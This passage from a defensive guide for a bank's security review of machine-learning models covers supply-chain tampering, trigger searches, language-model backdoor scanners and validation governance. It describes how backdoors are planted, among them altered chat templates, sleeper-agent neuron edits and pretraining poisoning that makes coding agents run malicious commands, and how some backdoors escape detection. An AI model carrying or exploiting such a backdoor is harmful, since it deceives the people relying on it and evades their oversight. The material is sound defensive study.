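The intake record should list the publisher, commit, digests, scanner versions, findings, any conversion, the isolated run and the decision. If the bank uses an automatic gate like the one Tan and colleagues propose, the gate can require this record before it lets the model through.

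### Clean parameters, altered behaviour

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, several of which affect its answers. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and assigns each a number. If someone edited it to give a suspicious merchant's name the same numbers as a supermarket's, an unaltered text encoder would treat the two as the same merchant. A configuration file contains settings, such as which script defines the model's structure. A chat template adds text around each message to a language model, and wrapper code prepares inputs and edits outputs.

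*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested altered templates on 18 language models. When the input contained the backdoor's trigger, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy did not measurably change on ordinary inputs. Because the alterations were in the templates, a reviewer who examined only the models' parameters would not have found them.

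Configuration files can also cause outside code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security firm JFrog on a fake model whose configuration file directed the loading software to scripts that stole credentials. The scripts ran only if the user had switched on a setting that allows a repository's own code to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers switched on this setting in the same line of code that named a flagged model, so reviewers should search the bank's code for the setting.

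Reading configuration files by hand is slow, and most that look suspicious are harmless. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used a language model to check 1,000 samples that simple rules had flagged, and only two were malicious. A bank that uses a few dozen outside models can still read each one's configuration by hand.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed that a wrapper and a configuration file can together change a model's output without changing its parameters. They tested this with harmless changes, such as an added banner, on fifteen language and image-reading models. When signatures covered the parameters but not these text files, the change still appeared in 75–82% of outputs from the five main models. Signing the whole folder, including the text files, blocked the change.

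They also propose a runtime check, called TIF-BAH, which compares the wrapper with the digest of a trusted copy before each run, blocks the run if they differ, and records which wrapper produced the output. The method needs a clean copy to compare against. If the wrapper was already malicious when the bank downloaded it, it will pass both the signature check and the runtime check, so someone has to read it first.

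### Models whose code and data the vendor withholds

Some vendors sell a model but keep its code and training data secret. If the vendor delivers a file or packaged program, reviewers can still compute its digest, scan it and run it in isolation. If the bank sends its transactions to the vendor's servers instead, reviewers have no file to examine, and the vendor can replace the model at any time.

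In both cases, the reviewers should ask for evidence. Tan and colleagues list "release claims", which are statements a supplier can make about how to use an artefact safely. They make a good starting point for a request:

- the version and digest of the model
- the file format, and whether the file includes code
- scan results, with the names and versions of the tools
- a summary of performance and security tests
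- the permissions and network access the model needs

The reviewers should also ask for records showing where the training data and labels came from and who could change them. A vendor that won't send these records may let reviewers read them at its offices, or let an outside assessor examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Without either, the bank can't independently check the vendor's claims, even if the vendor signs them.

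After the sale, the vendor has much less reason to cooperate, so the bank should secure its access to evidence in the contract.

| Contract term | What it gives the bank |
|---|---|
| Notice before each change to the model, with a new version number | Time to repeat the review |
| Prompt notice of any intrusion into training or release systems | A chance to stop using the model |
| Right to inspect records or appoint an assessor | Evidence beyond the vendor's own statements |
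| Permission for security testing | Tests that standard terms may forbid |
| Retention of old versions and training records | Material for a later investigation |
| The same duties for the vendor's subcontractors | Information about outside labellers and data suppliers |

Small customers may not get all of these terms. Notice of changes is probably the most valuable one for a hosted model, because every other piece of evidence applies to a particular version.

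The bank can partly check for unannounced changes itself by sending the vendor the same 5,000 test transactions every week and comparing the answers. If a new version changes the decision on one transaction in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 answers will change is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. Comparing exact scores would detect more changes, since almost any retraining will shift some of them. The test works only if the service normally gives the same answer to the same input, and the bank should mix the transactions into ordinary traffic so that the vendor can't easily recognise them.

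This test shows that the model has changed but not whether the change is harmful. It will also probably miss a backdoor, because the 5,000 transactions are unlikely to include the trigger. Reviewers can run some other tests for hidden behaviour on a hosted model, but not those that need access to its parameters.

### The fraud model's text encoder

The hypothetical bank's developers downloaded the text encoder before the review began. The folder contains a pickle file of parameters, a tokenizer, a configuration file and a short Python script. The encoder isn't a chat model, so it has no chat template.

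| Check | What the reviewers find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The publisher's website links to the same hub account | Record the link and account name |
| Version | The training script requests the encoder by name only, so retraining could fetch a different version | Find the commit that matches the bank's copy and specify it in the script |
| Scan | One scanner passes the pickle file, another flags one function | Look up the function, which rebuilds a standard type of layer |
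| Configuration | It directs the loading software to the Python script | Use an approved library's version of the same structure and leave the script out |
| Tokenizer | It is identical to that of the well-known model the encoder is based on | Record both digests |
| Conversion | The publisher offers no safetensors copy | Convert the file in isolation and compare the results for 10,000 merchant names |
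| Isolated run | No new programs or connection attempts | Keep the log |

The reviewers approve the converted folder, add all its files to the signed manifest and store it on the bank's own server. Both the training code and the payment system must load the encoder from there. The classifier learned from the original encoder's output, so if the converted version gave noticeably different numbers, the developers would have to retrain the classifier.

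The developers had already loaded the pickle file on several machines before anyone examined it. If it was malicious, converting it now would not undo the damage. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake OpenAI package on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password and key stored on it. The reviewers should list every machine that loaded the original encoder, so the bank knows which ones to wipe if someone later finds malicious code in the file.

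## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

After checking the data, code and files, the bank's reviewers may still have doubts, because they relabelled only a sample of the processor's work and don't know what data the publisher used to train the text encoder. The remaining evidence is in the behaviour and parameters of the finished model.

### Searching for a trigger

If a small patch makes an image classifier give the attacker's answer, a small change exists that moves almost any image to that answer. In a clean model, such a change usually has to be larger. Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, searches for it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call it one of the seminal defences. For each label t that the model can give, the method looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise:

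average over x of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image and f is the model. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the corresponding pixel of the pattern Δ. The loss ℓ is small when the model answers t. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures how much of the image has changed, and λ sets the penalty for a large change. The search adjusts m and Δ in small steps in the direction that reduces the total fastest.

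The reviewers then compare the mask sizes. Suppose a traffic-sign model has ten labels, and the search finds masks of 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 67, 70 and 72 pixels for nine of them but only 12 for the tenth. The median size is 63.5 pixels, and the median distance from it is 3.5. Neural Cleanse scores each mask by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median distance, and treats an unusually small mask as suspicious if its score is above 2. The tenth label scores 51.5/5.19, or about 9.9.

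This comparison can't work for the fraud model, which has only two labels. The median of two sizes is always halfway between them, so both get the same score of 0.67 (1/1.4826), however small one of them is. The reviewers would instead have to run the same search on several clean models of the same kind and compare the sizes across models. They would also have to restrict the search to valid transactions, since a blend of two merchant categories is meaningless.

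### Searching a model made of decision trees

If the classifier consists of decision trees, the search has nothing to indicate how to change the input, because a tree's output changes in steps and a tiny change to a purchase amount usually has no effect. There is also little evidence on how well any detector works on such models. TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, tested detectors on models for images, text, reinforcement learning, PDF malware and network traffic. The malware and traffic models are probably the closest to the bank's, but good results on them don't show that a method works on trees trained on card transactions.

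Decision trees can be searched differently because they compare values with fixed thresholds. The model treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same way, so a program needs to try only one value from each range. Suppose the model has 50 columns with 20 thresholds each, and the reviewers take 100 known frauds and score a million altered transactions a second.

| Columns changed at once | Versions of each fraud | Time for 100 frauds |
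|---|---|---|
| Two | 490,000 | 49 seconds |
| Three | 157 million | Just over four hours |
| Five | 6.8 trillion | Over 20 years |

Many changes that turn "fraud" into "legitimate" will be harmless. For example, reducing a purchase from $2,000 to $5 should make it look less like fraud. The reviewers are looking for one combination of values that changes the model's answer to "legitimate" on nearly all 100 frauds, including ones that otherwise have little in common. When they find one, they can look up the training rows that contain it. If most of those rows came from the processor already labelled "legitimate", the reviewers have a strong reason to relabel them all.

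### Testing cases from the threat list

The reviewers can use the list of possible attackers from the scoping stage to narrow the search. The fraud gang, for example, can choose the merchant, amount and time, but it can't easily change the cardholder's past spending. The reviewers therefore copy 1,000 known frauds, change the merchant, amount and time in each copy to a rare but valid combination, and count how many of the copies the model still catches.

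Suppose the model catches 900 of the originals but only 20 of the copies with one combination. The drop alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the combination may be typical of honest customers. So the reviewers also run the copies through the model they trained without the processor's batch. If that model catches 850 of the copies, the difference almost certainly comes from the processor's rows.

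To look for behaviour planted by a dishonest employee, the reviewers might also give the model examples of fraud on staff cards or at merchants linked to the employee. To check for tampering by the encoder's publisher, they could add unusual characters or words to 10,000 merchant names and see whether any addition makes the encoder give very different names nearly the same numbers. These tests need few resources and work on any type of model, including one on a vendor's server, but they cover only the patterns that the reviewers think of.

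### Comparing the model with a clean one

The most useful comparison for a downloaded model may be with the original model it was based on. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable AI agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units of a neural network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique requires no retraining and makes the agent execute the attacker's command when a trigger appears.

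A reviewer with a trusted copy of the original could find such an edit by comparing the two files parameter by parameter. But if the publisher of the bank's encoder trained it further on new text, nearly every parameter will differ, and the comparison will be of little use. Without a trusted copy, AI may help, since Microsoft found that frontier agents can identify the anomalous edits.

Reviewers without a clean model can try to make one by distillation, training new "student" models to copy the suspect model's answers. If the training inputs don't contain the trigger, the students have little opportunity to learn the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that statistically comparing a suspect model with several students was one of the most successful methods in TrojAI when detectors had little data.

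### Examining parameters and internal activity

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and in TrojAI it worked best on small models when the detector had first learned from a reference set of clean and backdoored ones. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. A bank could build a reference set by training, say, 100 clean fraud models and 100 with invented triggers, but the detector might then recognise only similar triggers.

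Other methods examine a network's activations, the outputs of its layers. The TrojAI evaluators tested one of the simplest on backdoors in 40 language models. They computed the average activations for inputs that triggered the backdoor and for inputs that didn't. They then scored each new input by how far its activations lay in the direction from the non-triggering average to the triggering one.

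The results are reported as ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen input that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average across backdoors, using the best layer for each, was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the attacker's output immediately followed the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

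In language models with one billion and eight billion parameters, *LLM Forensics* (2026) also found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

Both experiments used known triggers. A reviewer without one can't compute the first average, so these methods are more useful after an incident or a search has revealed a trigger. The reviewer could then use them to check whether variants of the trigger activate the same backdoor.

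### The results of TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, started TrojAI in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen. Trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it needed much more computing time than weight analysis.

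In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored an ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning they rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

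A fraud gang with 500 stolen cards may not need a backdoor that works 95% of the time, because a backdoor that works half the time would still be worth a lot of money. The TrojAI score for weaker backdoors is therefore probably the most important one for a bank, but that score was unreliable on language models.

Detectors also tended to overfit to their own round, and several that did well on one set of image classifiers did poorly on those from other rounds. Many were robust to changes in the network's structure but very sensitive to how long or how fast the developers had trained it. A bank that buys a detector should therefore test it on the bank's own models, including some with planted backdoors, before relying on the vendor's figures.

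False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted the shortcut, but an attacker can still exploit it. A fraud model might similarly learn that purchases at one type of merchant are always safe. The reviewers should report such a shortcut even if they find no tampering, since a fraud gang would benefit from it as much as from a planted one.

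### Scanning language models

Trigger search is harder for language models, because there are so many possible phrases to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

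1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It finds strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It adds pieces of the strings to ordinary prompts and scores each piece by its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

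The score in the third step is a loss, so lower values are more suspicious. For a candidate x, averaged over a set of prompts, it is:

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

Each term measures one effect that a real trigger tends to have. L_attn is low when the model makes little use of the candidate in processing the rest of the prompt, because it processes a real trigger almost separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes predictable, and L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The Greek letters are weights.

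In models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that made it write insecure code. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

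Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and has been tried only on language models. The scanner can't examine the fraud classifier, and it isn't suited to the text encoder because the encoder produces numbers instead of text.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) later ran the scanner on 18 models that poisoning had biased on particular tasks, without a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, but fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. A person reading that text might have noticed a problem, so reviewers should keep it and read at least a sample.

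Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a planted backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the trigger. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

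### Backdoors in coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent can do more than produce a wrong answer, because the agent runs commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on the machine where the agent works. The work comes from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team and concerns post-training, the stage at which developers turn a general language model into an agent.

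Poisoning can also happen earlier, in the first stage of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used in that stage. The backdoor survived three later training stages, and the finished agent ran a malicious command when the trigger appeared. In a four-billion-parameter model, the attack worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and 10% of the time when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. The backdoor did not reduce the agent's performance on clean inputs.

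If the bank's developers use an agent to write training code, the agent's model belongs in the review. Microsoft's scanner would need adapting because its final step looks for fixed sentences and insecure code, not commands. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could add other scoring functions. In the meantime, reviewers can give the agent many ordinary tasks on an isolated machine, vary the file names and paths, and compare the commands it runs with what each task requires.

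### Removing a backdoor

The most reliable remedy for the fraud classifier is to correct the data and retrain from scratch, which costs little. Replacing the encoder with one from another source is also fairly easy. Repairing an existing model matters more when the model is large and the firm can't afford to retrain it.

Further training on clean examples may not remove a backdoor. The coding-agent backdoor remained after such training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Selective amnesia, a method tested in TrojAI, instead trains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset.

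TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (a₀ − a₁)/a₀ × c₁/c₀

Here a₀ and a₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and c₀ and c₁ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after it. A repair that cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% and accuracy from 98% to 96% would score 0.93 × 0.98, or 0.91.

In one test on image classifiers, the best method for removing a backdoor reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and left accuracy on clean images at 96%. Deleting suspicious parameters left the attack's success rate at 24% and accuracy at 71%. The best method was trained on 288 networks, half of them with backdoors, and few firms have a similar collection. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because some of the backdoor may remain after a repair that appears to work.

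### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can escape every efficient test. In cryptography, a test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem has two versions.

The first backdoor can be added to any model, but it assumes that the tester can only send the model inputs and see its answers. It activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, like the one on the reviewers' manifest. Finding such an input without the private key would require forging a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is secure.

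The second version assumes that the tester can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It holds for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently tell the resulting model from one trained honestly.

Testing is still useful, because the theorem shows only that an attacker can build such a backdoor, and the scanners above found many backdoors of other kinds. The first version doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the model, where a signature check might be obvious. The second has been proved only for particular algorithms, which do not include the decision trees that banks commonly use. It also depends on the attacker controlling the random numbers. If the bank's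 own system chooses the seed and the reviewers can reproduce the model exactly from it, the attacker should not be able to use this method.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The backdoor works only if the model learns, during training, the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the defender's attempt to learn the rule succeeded or failed together.

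This is reassuring about the 100 altered labels, but of limited help to the reviewers. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples, correctly marked as containing the trigger or not. The bank would have these only after an attack or a successful data examination. The proof also covers only working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can find, even if the defender can only query the model. They use random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones.

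For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model has a backdoor triggered by the input 7. The defender picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20, so the model never receives the trigger. The answers are 81 and 60, and their difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The method depends on a known pattern in the correct answers, and nobody knows a comparable rule for card fraud, so the bank can't use it here.

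### Interpreting an alarm or a clean result

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate of backdoors. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
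| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. A bank that rejected every flagged model would discard about 55 clean models for each backdoored one. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 94,915, or about 1 in 9,500.

A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of real alarms to about 24% among models that both flagged, assuming the two make mistakes independently. But if a natural shortcut in a clean model causes a false alarm in one trigger search, it may well cause one in another, so the second test should use a different method.

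The 90% detection rate also has to apply to the kind of backdoor the bank might face. If the scanner can't detect half of the possible kinds at all, its overall rate falls to 45%, and a clean result lowers the risk only to about 1 in 1,700. There is no published detection rate for a tree-based fraud model, so the bank would have to estimate one by planting its own backdoors.

Evidence from earlier checks changes the calculation much more. Suppose the label audit found that one person had marked several frauds as legitimate, and the reviewers now put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. With the same scanner, two-thirds of alarms would be real. After a clean scan, the risk would still be about 1 in 87, more than ten times the risk for an ordinary model before any scan.

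## Deciding the outcome and handing the model to validators

The reviewers' findings vary in strength, and include an alarm that is probably false and an audit that covered one label in 20. Someone at the bank has to decide what to do with the model based on these findings, and the validators need to know the reasons.

### Before validation, alongside it or within it

Supervisors have published little about the order of security review and validation. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a study of banks by Singapore's regulator, MAS, describes how the teams responsible for technology, data, legal matters and suppliers confirm that they have finished their checks before a model goes live. Some of these checks cover cyber-security, but MAS doesn't say whether those were done before or after validation.

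*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, treats performance testing and cyber risk as separate practices but sets no order between them. The 17 considerations that Linklaters lists from an AI risk handbook by financial and technology firms in Singapore don't set an order either.

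Each firm therefore has to choose for itself. Suppose a security review takes three weeks, validation takes six, and correcting a problem, retraining and rechecking the model takes one more week. After retraining, the validators have to repeat their tests because the old results apply to a version of the model that the firm won't use.

| Arrangement | Total time if nothing needs fixing | Total time if the model needs retraining | Validation work lost to retraining |
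|---|---|---|---|
| Security review first | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | None |
| Both at once | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | Up to 3 weeks |
| One team does both, security last | 9 weeks | 16 weeks | Up to 6 weeks |

If one security review in ten leads to retraining, running the review and validation at the same time saves, on average, 2.7 weeks and wastes at most 0.3 weeks of the validators' work. The loss is probably smaller, because their assessment of the model's design still applies after retraining.

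Working in parallel also lets the security team use the validators' unexpected findings to decide where to look. The tests in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* include comparing performance across subgroups and looking for patterns in a model's errors. Suppose the validators find that the fraud model catches 90% of all fraud but only three of 20 frauds at one type of merchant. Either a lack of examples or tampering could explain the gap, so the security reviewers know to examine the training rows for that merchant type first.

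One of the best reasons to finish the security review before validation is that validators have to load the model, and a malicious file could compromise their machines. They also rely on data that someone may have altered. And once they have approved a model and the business has set a launch date, a reviewer who still has doubts about some labels will find it hard to hold the model back.

Making the security review part of validation suits small firms and less important models. One team reads the documentation once, and nothing gets lost between two reports. A medical device maker with a handful of engineers may not be able to staff two teams. But validators with no security training may rush the security questions. A combined team should do the security checks first, because a problem found at the end can waste the validation work already done.

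Many firms could combine the two approaches. The reviewers would freeze the version, inspect the files and check the test set before the validators load anything. The two teams would then work in parallel, and nobody would approve the model until both had finished. For the fraud model, the bank should complete the security review first, because this is its first review and the outside labels and downloaded encoder make retraining much more likely. If the chance of retraining were 50%, working in parallel would save only 1.5 weeks on average and could waste as much of the validators' time.

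### Who does what

Many banks divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence": the business units that take the risk, a separate risk function, and independent assurance, usually internal audit. The Financial Stability Board calls it essential that testing, evaluation, risk management and audit stay separate from development. The table shows how that principle applies to a security review.

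| Role | Responsibilities | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Supply files, logs and reasons for changes; propose and make corrections | Don't sign the manifest, hold the test set or judge their own corrections |
| Security reviewers | Carry out the checks, choose the outcome, write the record | Don't write the corrections |
| Validators | Confirm the version, assess whether the model works, report odd results | Don't treat a security pass as evidence of performance |
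| Internal audit | Checks whether reviews are rigorous and follow the bank's policy | Doesn't repeat reviews or approve models |
| Senior manager outside the fraud team | Accepts or refuses any remaining risk | Can't turn a rejection into a pass |

At the banks MAS studied, developers typically proposed fixes for problems found in validation, and validators had to agree to them before deployment. The same division works for security, because reviewers who write a fix would then be judging their own work. Internal audit has a limited role, following the Federal Reserve's guidance that auditors should generally evaluate model risk practices and not duplicate validation.

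### Finding independent reviewers

The Federal Reserve uses "effective challenge" to mean criticism by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get things changed. Few people know both security and machine learning well, so a bank may struggle to find even one reviewer with that expertise.

The simplest solution is to pair a security engineer with a data scientist from another part of the bank. The data scientist should not have worked on the fraud model or anything that feeds it, including the feature store. During the review, they should give up any write access to those systems and report to the head of security.

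Using a colleague as the reviewer is easier than finding an independent one but gives less protection. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that most banks required independent validation only for their riskier AI and accepted peer review for the rest, usually by a group that wasn't independent, such as another development team under the same management. Such a reviewer can find honest mistakes but may hesitate to accuse a colleague or delay a launch that their manager wants.

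A bank can also hire outside assessors, though the Federal Reserve expects it to oversee their work and define their role clearly. Fintech News Singapore describes a similar approach for vendors' AI, in which an auditor or other trusted body checks what the vendor won't show the customer. Outside assessors won't know which oddities are normal in the bank's data, so they will have to ask the developers and should then check the answers against the bank's records.

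Reviewers could also tamper with a model, so they should have read-only access to the original files, and two of them should sign the result.

### The four outcomes

The outcomes proposed below resemble the ways the Financial Stability Board says firms respond to poor performance results. Firms may do more testing and monitor the model more closely if concerns are mild, and may limit its use, redevelop it or retire it if results are worse.

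| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Effect on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The reviewers completed the planned checks and resolved every important finding | They traced all the labels and reproduced the model | Goes ahead |
| Pass with conditions | A known weakness remains, and a specific control covers it | The encoder's training data is unavailable, but behavioural tests found nothing | Goes ahead, with the conditions in view |
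| Return | A specific correction could solve the problem | Someone altered a group of labels | Waits for a new version |
| Reject | No available correction or evidence would make this version trustworthy | A vendor refuses all evidence about a highly material model | Does not start |

Each condition of a conditional pass needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing the deadline, such as switching the model off. Otherwise people soon treat the model as if it had passed without conditions.

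The reviewers should write down before the review which findings will lead to a return. The Financial Stability Board prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, and the same reasoning applies here. For example, a rule might require a return if any group of labels was changed from "fraud" to "legitimate" without a recorded reason. Without a rule, people under deadline pressure will probably find an innocent explanation for the change. MAS reports that banks' developers and validators agree performance thresholds together. In a security review, developers can know the rules, but they shouldn't know which rows the reviewers will sample.

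A bank can reject a model more easily if it has an alternative. In a case described by the Financial Stability Board, a large bank found that its new machine-learning model for trading did not consistently beat the existing model, and that the training data was unrepresentative. It postponed the new model and kept the old one. The bank's concern was performance, but a bank with a security concern could do the same.

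If the reviewers suspect deliberate tampering, they should preserve copies of the files and logs and inform the bank's incident team before sending the developers a list of altered rows. The list could warn the person responsible.

### The review record

The review record should contain enough detail for another reviewer to repeat the work, because validators can't tell from the word "pass" alone how much the reviewers checked.

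| Part of the record | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fraud model, version 3 | Digest of the signed manifest |
| Scope | Data and code | Each artefact examined, and each one left out, with the reason |
| Checks | Labels reviewed | Staff with access to customer disputes relabelled a random 1,000 of the processor's 20,000 transactions |
| Findings | Minor labelling issues | Five frauds marked legitimate, all under one labeller's account |
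| Untested matters | None | The encoder's original training data; firmware on the training machine |
| Remaining risk | Low | The number of altered labels that the audit could have missed, and what they could cost |

Much of the supporting evidence may already exist. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, banks commonly document their data sources, package versions, settings and random seeds so that others can reproduce a model. The record can refer to those documents by digest instead of copying them. A firm without its own template could start with a US framework for AI in financial services, described by Lowenstein Sandler, that has 230 control objectives and more than 400 pages of sample evidence for auditors and supervisors.

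The reviewers sign the record as an attestation tied to the manifest's digest. They should also limit who can read the record, because its list of what they did not test would show an attacker where to hide something next time. Developers should therefore receive only the findings they need to correct.

### What validators do with the record

1. They compute the digest of every file they received, compare the results with the signed manifest, and check that the record refers to that manifest.
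2. They read the untested matters and remaining risks, and decide whether to change their own tests.
3. They get the test set from whoever holds it, not from the developers, and check its digest too.
4. They report unexplained results to the security reviewers, even if the model meets its performance targets.
5. They put the manifest's digest in the validation report, so that the staff who deploy the model can make the same comparison.

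If a file's digest doesn't match, the validators should stop, even if the cause is probably innocent. For example, a developer may have compressed the encoder, but the security reviewers have not examined the compressed file.

Some banks studied by MAS also checked that the deployed model's scope, output and performance matched those of the validated one. Comparing digests shows whether the files are the same, but the bank still needs to compare outputs because the payment system may prepare the inputs differently.

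### Keeping the test set separate

A digest shows that nobody has changed the test set since the bank recorded it, but its labels may have been wrong from the start. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* gives the example of testing a fraud model against known frauds in historical data, a test that assumes the historical labels are right.

Suppose the bank had asked the same processor to label the test set, which contains 1,050 real frauds. Fifty of them carry the gang's trigger, and the accomplice has marked those 50 as legitimate. Suppose also that a clean model and a backdoored one each catch 900 of the other 1,000 frauds and wrongly flag 1,000 legitimate payments. The clean model also catches 45 of the 50 triggered frauds, while the backdoored model catches none.

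| | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of the real 1,050 | 900 (85.7%) | 945 (90.0%) |
| Frauds caught, according to the false labels | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |
| False alarms, according to the false labels | 1,000 | 1,045 |

The backdoored model is clearly worse when the labels are correct. With the processor's labels, both models have the same detection rate and the clean model appears to raise 45 more false alarms, so a validator choosing between them would pick the backdoored one.

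The test labels should therefore come from a different source, such as the bank's own investigators working from customer disputes. This takes time, because customers may not report a fraud for weeks or months. Using newer transactions doesn't help if the same accomplice labels them.

Someone outside the development team should also hold the test set. The validators are the natural choice, and the security reviewers can audit a sample of its labels. Developers submit a model and receive only its overall scores, and the holder logs each submission. Withholding the test set stops developers from copying its rows into the training data, and limiting submissions makes it harder to pick a version that scored well by luck.

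### Urgent use before validation

In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, but the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations. Skipping the security review is riskier than delaying validation, because monitoring may not reveal a backdoor until customers dispute the payments it let through. The urgent need for a fraud model may also come from a sudden wave of fraud, which an attacker could have caused to get the model into use quickly.

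Even in an emergency, the reviewers have time to record the version, inspect the model file and packages, list who had write access, and compare how often each labeller reported fraud. The rest of the review should start at once, and the emergency approval should expire on a fixed date.

Meanwhile, the bank can run the old model alongside the new one and stop a payment if either flags it. A gang with a trigger then has to get past both. If the old model catches 80% of fraud and has no backdoor, it will still stop about four in five of the gang's purchases. Running both models will also cause more false alarms, up to their combined total. This protection fails if both models were trained on the same altered labels, so the reviewers should check when the processor's data first entered training.

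### Which changes require which checks

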